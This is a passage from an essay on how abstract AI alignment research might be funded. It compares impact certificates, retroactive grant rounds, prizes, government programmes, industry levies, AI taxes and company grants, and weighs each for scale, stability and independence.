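Investors became involved in paying for results after the fact in 2023, when Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, promised to buy certificates in forecasting projects. Manifund built the website. To comply with American securities law, the organisers sold certificates only to accredited investors, who are worth more than $1 million or earn at least $200,000 a year, so people on ordinary incomes could not take part.

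Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* reports that investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. About six months later, five judges valued each project, and Alexander offered the median of their figures. At those prices, only one project, a series of workshops at the University of Maryland, made its investor money. Its certificate had cost $300 and sold for $7,500. Alexander and Manifund's founder, Chen, chose to pay more than the median for two other projects they liked. That brought the total payout to about $31,000, less than the investors had spent.

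Alexander gave the trial four out of ten. The investors were poor at predicting what the judges would value. Their largest investment, $8,000, subsidised prediction markets that the judges thought added little to what was already known. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news-style page of forecasts, because its founder priced it at $20,000. He built it with his own money, and the judges valued it at $6,000.

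The judges also disagreed with one another. For Devansh Mehta's attempt to create a market in impact certificates for Indian journalism, four judges recommended fairly small payments and the fifth recommended $50,000. The median was $1,000. The average would have been at least $10,000, and one enthusiastic judge, right or wrong, would have determined most of it. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* describes this as a general trade-off in which medians smooth out disagreement, while averages carry more information but are more fragile.

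Mehta's project was also unfinished, so the judges still had to make a prediction. Alexander offered a choice between $1,000 immediately and anywhere from nothing to $10,000 after a later judgement.

In 2024 Alexander and Manifund ran a larger market for projects that his grants programme had rejected. This time anyone could invest, but according to Astral Codex Ten, returns would be paid as credit that investors could only give to charity. Five funds agreed to consider buying the certificates. According to Manifund (2024), 12 projects raised about $50,000 in total. There were fewer investors than the organisers had hoped, so Manifund recruited 24 volunteers and gave them $500 each to invest. One donor funded this and later gave one of the volunteers another $5,000.

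The promised buyers have not been very dependable. Alexander had promised to judge finished projects by the same standard as new applications. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds*, he calls this "meaningless/underspecified", because only a finished project has a track record. When he announced his next grants in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), he had still not got to the certificates. Another of the five buyers, the Long-Term Future Fund, is closing.

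Manifund's third market paid $16,000 to 12 projects that helped the prediction site Manifold. The judges put a value on the work every month, and fewer of them took part each time. The best projects had attracted no investors, which suggested to Manifund that a simple prize would have worked just as well.

Chen reviews these trials in *What happened to impact markets?* and concludes that small markets are not worth the complication, because few people have an investor's judgement and coordinating everyone is expensive. He still thinks impact markets are the best known way to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale. Nobody signed up when he proposed a session about them at a 2026 conference where Christiano and Alexander were both speakers.

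### Optimism's rounds and Gitcoin's judges

Optimism has paid for results on a larger scale and without certificates. It promised to fund public goods with its profits from ordering transactions. In its first round, in October 2021, it paid $1 million to 58 projects that had already helped Optimism or Ethereum, an average of about $17,000 each. According to Buterin's *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (2021), 22 chosen "badge holders" divided the money by a quadratic vote, a group he presents as a compromise between a small board and a public ballot.

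The promise of later payment is supposed to persuade people to start useful projects and investors to back them. After the second round, many recipients told Optimism they were surprised to be paid. Optimism's *RetroPGF2* reasonably concludes that the scheme had not yet had this effect, since people cannot have been working for a reward they did not expect.

Another problem with having a few dozen judges vote is that they may vote tactically. A judge who wants a project to receive $20,000 may vote for a larger amount to pull the result up. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* recommends a different voting rule, under which judges cannot gain by misstating their views.

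Other blockchain organisations have copied Optimism. The Filecoin network has paid out more than 580,000 of its own tokens over several rounds, according to Gitcoin's *Case Studies*. Gitcoin ran a retroactive round alongside its quadratic one in GG23 and paid over $600,000 to 30 established projects.

Gitcoin (2025) divided its 61 judges into experts and regulars and compared how the two groups weighed different measures of success. The regulars agreed fairly closely and cared most about whether projects kept their developers and donors. The experts gave more weight to growth and to attracting new contributors, but their views varied much more. Gitcoin also found that many judges were unsure what counted as impact.

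This is some evidence against Buterin's principle. If it is easier to agree on what was useful, we would expect the people who know most to agree at least as well as everyone else. Perhaps the experts noticed real differences that the regulars missed, in which case their disagreement was informative. Either way, they were judging software with users and donors to count, and growth in economic activity was the best predictor of what a project received. There are no comparable figures for a theorem about agents, except perhaps citations.

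### Prizes for stated problems

With a prize, the sponsor publishes a problem and a sum, then pays whoever solves it. For example, Altair hoped to prove that a device which regulates something approximately must contain an approximate model of it. A sponsor could offer $50,000 for a proof. Specialists would only have to check the proof, and someone with no track record could win. Small donors could also fund the prize and get their money back if nobody had solved the problem by a deadline.

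Researchers competing for a prize have to support themselves while they work. If five theorists each spend six months on the problem, their time costs about $125,000 at Dovetail's rate, and one of them receives $50,000. The other four have in effect funded most of the research with unpaid work. Prizes therefore suit people who already have a salary, much as Experiment.com does.

A sponsor can reduce this problem by paying part of the money in advance. The Token Engineering Commons, a blockchain group, funded 18 projects through an ordinary Gitcoin round and later rewarded nine of them for what they had achieved.

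Certificates could help too, because an entrant can sell a share of a possible prize. Alexander gives an example in a post preserved in the archive entry *Manifund*. An essayist thinks an essay has a 10% chance of winning $50,000 and an investor thinks the chance is 20%, so both expect to gain if the investor buys the rights for $7,500. Manifund tried this in 2023 with an Open Philanthropy contest that offered $225,000 for essays about AI. In its review of 2023, Manifund called the attempt "kind of a flop". Only five essays took part and none won, though Manifund had approached the organisers too late for an official partnership.

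A harder problem for alignment is that someone has to state the question first. Much of the work in agent foundations is a search for the right definitions, and Rapoport promised "a major result or definition". A sponsor who could write down exactly what the definition must achieve would already have done a good part of the research. If the sponsor instead offers money for "the best new idea about agents", the judges again have to decide what matters. Prizes look most useful later in a research programme, once someone has turned a vague worry into a conjecture.

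### When success leaves no trace

Paying for results after the fact relies on a project's value becoming clear over time. For abstract safety work, time may help very little, because the judges, like donors, cannot tell whether research prevented a disaster or the disaster was never going to happen.

Alexander has had a milder version of this problem with ordinary science. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, he reviews about $3 million of grants and is most ambivalent about the scientific ones. Many of the researchers published papers, but he found it "hard to judge whether anything useful has changed". One grant paid for a survey on human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. He thought the paper was great but could not measure its effect. Lobbying groups impressed him more, though he suspects lobbyists may just be better at sounding successful.

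Waiting longer would help in some cases. A commenter on *Invest in ACX Grants projects* (2024) thought funders could judge the value of supporting a graduate student much better after five to ten years. But by then, based on the figures in the earlier table, the delay alone would have eliminated most or all of the investors' profit.

Judging late still has some value because the judges can see whether the theorist finished, whether the proof is correct and whether other researchers have built on it. They would be paying for good theory and partly trusting that it makes AI safer. Grantmakers today make the same assumption with less information about the theory.

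### Harmful gambles

A certificate can never be worth less than zero, which distorts what investors will back. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* explains that investors profit if a project does good but pay nothing if it does harm.

The $20,000 project with a 10% chance of being worth $300,000 might also have a 10% chance of instead teaching careless developers to build a more dangerous system and doing $1 million of damage. On average, it would then do $30,000 of good and $100,000 of harm, so nobody should fund it, but the investors would still expect to receive $30,000 for their $20,000.

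Startup funding has the same fault, since investors don't usually pay for harm to outsiders. Researchers funded by a grantmaker don't pay for it either, but the grantmaker has no profit to gain and can refuse to fund work that might do harm. The worry is more serious in AI safety because research meant to make systems safer can also make them more capable, and people disagree for years about which effect was larger.

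Several people have proposed remedies:

- Judges could refuse to reward gambles that looked bad at the start, however well they turned out. A comment in *Being an individual alignment grantmaker* calls a version of this "attributed impact".
- Organisers could screen projects before investors see them. Alexander did this in 2024 and singled out AI safety as an area where the danger was greatest.
- Sellers could buy insurance that pays out if a project does harm. Payor suggests that insurers should have to hold enough certificates in good projects to outweigh the harm they cover.

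The most direct solution is to refuse to reward bad gambles, but then judges must work out how much a project was worth before its outcome was known, which is the task retroactive funding was meant to spare them. It also requires every buyer to be careful. If ten possible buyers each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a harmful project, the chance that at least one will pay for it is about 65%. Insurance would work for modest damage but not for a catastrophe, because no insurer could cover the loss and there might be no survivors to make a claim.

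Screening seems the most practical of these options for a small market, where a few specialists could read every proposal. However, investors lose some independence because they can back only what the screeners allow.

### Who buys the results

According to Manifund's review of 2023, the final buyer is the hardest participant to find, because most donors want to pay for future work. The buyers in these trials were a popular blogger with his own donors, a blockchain's treasury and a handful of grantmaking funds. Two of the five funds in the 2024 market depended heavily on one large funder each, the Survival and Flourishing Fund on Tallinn and the Long-Term Future Fund on Open Philanthropy.

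To make a profit, an investor has to predict what these funders will like. A theorist whose approach the funders find hopeless will therefore look like a bad investment, unless the investor expects the finished work to change their minds. It sometimes does, and certificates could add the most in those cases. For example, the regrantors who paid for Timaeus's first months got nothing back to spend on the next unknown group, although Coefficient Giving later backed the organisation Timaeus merged with. Chen thinks an ideal system would repay such early funders.

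He now suggests using ordinary companies for the same purpose. A researcher would set up a company, small funders would buy shares in it, and a large funder would later pay the company for its results or buy shares at a higher price. The law on shares already exists, so nobody would need to invent a new instrument. This might suit a group that builds tools for testing AI models, but a company whose only product is theorems about agents would have one or two possible customers, the same foundations that theorists apply to now.

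If small donors were the buyers instead, they would be even more tempted than usual to free-ride. Someone who gives $50 towards a future theorem can hope to make it slightly more likely, but a published theorem is available to everyone whether or not anyone rewards its author. The only reason to pay for it is to encourage the next theorist, who has to believe that thousands of strangers will pay again in five years. Chen guesses that God, or a superintelligent AI that shares our values, will eventually pay for all this good work.

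## Taxes, levies and company money

Donations, refund contracts and impact certificates all leave people free to keep their money and benefit from the research anyway. A tax removes that choice, which is why economists usually recommend taxes for public goods such as street lighting and defence. In the invented example used earlier, $1 million of research was worth $10 to each person on Earth. If the British government raised the $1 million from its 69 million people, each would pay about 1.5 cents for research worth $10 to them.

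A government can levy a tax without knowing how much it ought to spend, and governments can also free-ride on one another. Fewer than 1% of the people the hypothetical research would protect live in Britain, so a British minister might wait for the United States to pay. On these figures waiting would be foolish, because the British public alone would gain safety worth $690 million, but no finance ministry has reliable figures like these.

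### Britain's Alignment Project

In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme for alignment research, with a little over £15 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners later brought the total to £27 million (about $36 million).

More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff at the AI Security Institute scored each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the team's ability. They shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, then passed the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Sixty projects received funding, about 7.5% of applications. The average award was roughly £450,000, and *The Alignment Project* gives a range of £50,000 to £1 million.

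Taxpayers supplied only part of this money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The other partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, several philanthropic funds, and Canadian and Australian public bodies.

The announcement doesn't divide the money between theory and applied work, but it describes three of the projects:

- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are using the mathematics of rules, incentives and information to study how to control AI systems, including what a system should remember and what it should forget.
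- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make its results easier to predict.
- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

Of the three showcase projects, the first is clearly abstract, the second combines theory with experiments, and the third is mainly an attempt to build something. If a third of the £27 million went to theory, that £9 million could pay 250 people for a year at Dovetail's rate of £36,000. Three projects are weak evidence for that share, but even a tenth of the £27 million would be far more than any crowdfunding campaign for this kind of work has raised.

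The programme has been less dependable than its size suggests. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round, and the institute expected to take applications that summer. The institute later closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A theorist who had planned a year around the second round would have needed other income.

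When the UK government launched the Alignment Project, Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, which Irving now leads, is more than four times the project's total.

### Other public programmes

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) supports some of the most abstract government-funded work in this area. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and how they relate, and on formal verification, which means proving that a system meets its specification. ARIA set aside £59 million for the whole programme, Safeguarded AI, which also pays for software and applications.

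The American government's main body for testing advanced AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a budget of $15 million. The Washington think tank Third Way considers this too little to assess models systematically, so hardly any is left for long-term theory. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger centre that would also do research and would cost $67 million to $155 million a year.

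Other American agencies have paid for research directly. In 2023 the NSF announced $10.9 million for work on safe machine-learning systems, sharing the cost with Open Philanthropy, the field's largest private funder. DARPA, the military research agency, has a programme called AI Quantified to find mathematical guarantees about what AI systems can do. That is much closer to agent foundations than most government work on AI.

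In 2025, the European Commission invited bids for technical AI safety contracts worth €9.08 million, to help its AI Office assess dangers such as loss of control and biological weapons. The contracts are for tests and tools for a regulator, so a theorist would have little to contribute. The EU's general research budget also supports "trustworthy" AI, a label that covers ordinary reliability and fairness as well as preventing disasters.

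Public grants often come with conditions that suit laboratories better than theorists. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, its Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 to researchers at universities and non-profits. Applicants must show a clear path to practical impact, and the institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones. Rapoport would have needed an institution to apply through and savings to live on, and would have had to promise milestones for finding a definition that did not yet exist.

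### What voters notice

A government can fund infra-Bayesianism even if taxpayers have never heard of it. But ministers have to defend their budgets, and spending on a danger that has been in the news is easier to defend.

In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, more than four times the total for the Alignment Project. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the announcement to growing concern about security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The Treasury says the money will support the institute's testing and research, especially on new AI systems and technical standards. The same package includes £165 million for protection against biological threats and, after public reports of AI systems breaking into computers,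 £60 million for cyber defence and £70 million for finding software weaknesses.

Some of the £120 million may reach theorists through the institute's academic grants. But a government that responds to incidents will tend to fund work on the last incident, while theory is meant for systems that don't exist yet. Popular support may not speed up funding, since NASA took 17 years to commit to a budget for its asteroid telescope after Congress ordered the search. Obscurity can occasionally help a small programme, because few voters know enough about a £27 million grant scheme to object to it.

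### How an industry levy works

A levy is a compulsory charge on one industry, usually for a stated purpose. American farmers have used levies for decades to pay for shared research and advertising, through what they call check-off programmes. Cotton growers have had one since Congress passed the Cotton Research and Promotion Act in 1966. It now works like this:

1. The first company to handle a grower's cotton deducts $1 per bale plus 0.5% of the cotton's value. At 70 cents a pound, a 480-pound bale is worth $336, so the grower pays $2.68.
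2. The company sends the money to the Cotton Board, whose members are growers and importers appointed by the Secretary of Agriculture.
3. The board pays a non-profit company, Cotton Incorporated, to carry out research and advertising under a budget that the Department of Agriculture approves.

At first, growers could ask for their money back, which made the levy effectively a donation. Those who took refunds could free-ride, because they still benefited from better farming methods and from the advertising. Congress abolished the refund in 1990, and growers approved the change in a vote the following year.

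Cotton growers gain from research that raises their yields or sales, but AI developers might lose from research that shows their products are unsafe or their whole training method is unsound. A board chosen by AI companies would have good reasons to prefer projects that help those companies release their next model. An AI levy could collect money the way the cotton programme does, but someone other than the payers should decide how to spend it.

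New York has already created a similar charge to pay for regulation. Under its RAISE Act, the largest AI developers must each pay a pro rata share of the cost of a new state office that will oversee them, according to the wiki article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The charge covers supervision and reports, not research, but once the state has a list of companies and a way to bill them, legislators could add a research charge fairly easily.

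Congress might intervene first. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would restrict state laws on AI model development for three years. It is unclear whether the draft will become law or how it would affect New York's charge.

### Proposals to tax AI

American politicians have many other ideas. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, revenue and tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, which is one reason to tax their revenue instead. In a poll that Ramzanali cites, 64% of swing-state voters supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies.

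The main proposals would spend the money on other things, however:

- Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as Fortune (2026) reports. The government would take the payment in shares, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) mentions dividends for the public and money for housing.
- Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would use contributions from technology firms to support workers, infrastructure and environmental repairs, according to Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*.
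- Senator Ron Wyden would use part of a new excise tax to help workers who lose their jobs to AI.
- Anthropic has itself proposed a tax on AI companies to help people whose jobs AI eliminates, as Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, reports.
- The head of the French developer Mistral has suggested charging 1% to 1.5% of revenue from AI models sold in Europe, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Mistral's CEO Proposes a European Revenue Levy on AI to Compensate Creators*. That money would go to the arts and media.

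These choices favour people whom voters can picture, such as laid-off workers and unpaid illustrators.

Even a very small levy would be large by the standards of abstract safety work. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. The table applies several rates to that one figure:

| Levy on revenue | Money raised in a year | Fellows it would pay at Dovetail's rate |
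|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $2 million | 40 |
| 0.1% | $20 million | 400 |
| 1% | $200 million | 4,000 |
| 1.5% | $300 million | 6,000 |

If OpenAI passed on the whole cost of a 0.1% levy, someone with a $20 monthly subscription would pay an extra 2 cents a month. The field could not find 4,000 competent theorists, so a higher rate would make sense only if the levy also paid for experiments and computing power.

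Faivre and Cen see three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harm, to share the gains more evenly, and to provide steady income for oversight. Companies already know how to file tax returns, and the US Senate can pass many tax measures by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But officials would have to decide what counts as AI revenue when, for example, a search engine answers a question with a language model. Companies might also move their sales or computing to another country. And a flat charge on revenue would not discourage recklessness, since a careless developer would pay the same rate as a careful one.

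Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes the reverse, a 25% tax credit for leading developers that invest in security and safety research. A company that spent $100 million on qualifying work would owe $25 million less in tax. The public would pay a quarter of the cost, but the company would choose the topics. Independent theorists would benefit only if a company hired them. If Ramzanali is right about profits, the credit would also be worth little to OpenAI or Anthropic now, unless the government paid it out in cash.

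### Grants from AI companies

AI developers already voluntarily pay for some outside research. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founders of an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. Part of the money came from philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn. The fund has concentrated on testing models and on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

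Companies often give products instead of cash. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 per grant in credits for Tinker, the company's service for further training existing models. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that Nvidia will give British safety researchers $50 million of computing power a year for five years. Each year's share is worth more than the whole Alignment Project. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models, twice what the government is putting in.

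Credits probably cost the giver less than their face value, because the usual price includes a profit. They are very useful to people who train or test models. Theorists could also use some to have AI systems search for proofs, which the best systems now do well, but credits can't cover the living expenses of the theorists who decide what is worth proving.

Company money also tends to follow public concern. Anthropic has committed an initial $200 million to research on how AI affects jobs and the economy, more than five times the budget of the Alignment Project.

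### Research paid for by the firms it examines

Medicine has the best evidence on how industry funding affects research. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 27% more likely to report favourable results than studies with other sponsors. A sponsor can produce such a gap without fraud, by choosing a weak rival treatment for the comparison or by funding the questions it expects to have favourable answers.

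A sponsor's choice of questions matters most in theoretical research. A theorem about agents isn't a test of any company's product, so a sponsor has little reason to interfere with the proof. But a company may never fund a theorist who suspects that its whole approach to AI is unsafe. The topics on Thinking Machines' list are sensible, and they include how much danger a model adds once anyone can download it. The company has an obvious interest in the answer because it had recently released two such models. To its credit, it also invites proofs that lasting safeguards are impossible.

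Tech Policy Press published a proposal for leading AI companies to pay into a common fund for outside assessments. It cites the collapse of Enron, the energy company whose auditor depended on it for large fees. With a pooled fund, no developer could reward or punish its own assessor. The companies would still share an interest in avoiding bad news about AI in general, so it also matters who runs the fund.

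The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution in the United States, has a stronger design. Since 1980 it has taken money from both the Environmental Protection Agency and motor vehicle makers. One committee chooses the research, a separate committee reviews the results, and the institute publishes them whether or not its sponsors like them. Industry groups had attacked two studies linking fine particles to early deaths. The institute reanalysed both studies in 2000 and largely confirmed their findings.

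The Frontier Model Forum began with some of this separation. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the AI Safety Fund, with advice from a committee that included independent experts and company staff. When Meridian closed in 2025, the forum took over managing the fund. The Alignment Project is probably safer from company influence, because a government institute runs the competition and OpenAI supplies only a fifth of the money. If OpenAI withdrew, though, a programme of the same size could award about twelve fewer grants of average size.

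### Comparing the three sources

| | Government grants | A levy on AI revenue | Company grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | £27 million for the Alignment Project | $20 million a year from 0.1% of OpenAI's 2025 figure | Over $10 million in the AI Safety Fund, and far more in credits |
| Stability | Ministers can cancel or postpone a round | Continues until legislators change it, but falls if AI revenue falls | A company can stop at any time |
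| Independence from AI companies | Good, though weaker when they share the cost | Good if they don't control the spending | Poor without a separate committee |
| Tolerance of unproven ideas | Ranges from category theory at ARIA to monthly milestones at the Challenge Fund | Depends on who makes the grants | Favours experiments on current models |

A levy looks best on paper, partly because none has been tried. Lawmakers could divert the proceeds to a more popular cause, or cut an existing research budget by the same amount. Government grants already exist and have funded substantive theoretical work, so expanding them is more practical for now.

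Public money would also leave a small group in charge of funding decisions. The people qualified to judge alignment proposals for a government often know, or later join, the organisations that Coefficient Giving supports, as Irving did. A theorist whose ideas they all find hopeless would gain nothing from a new tax. If $20 million were divided between four committees with different members, they would cost more to run than one, but an applicant rejected by one could try the other three.
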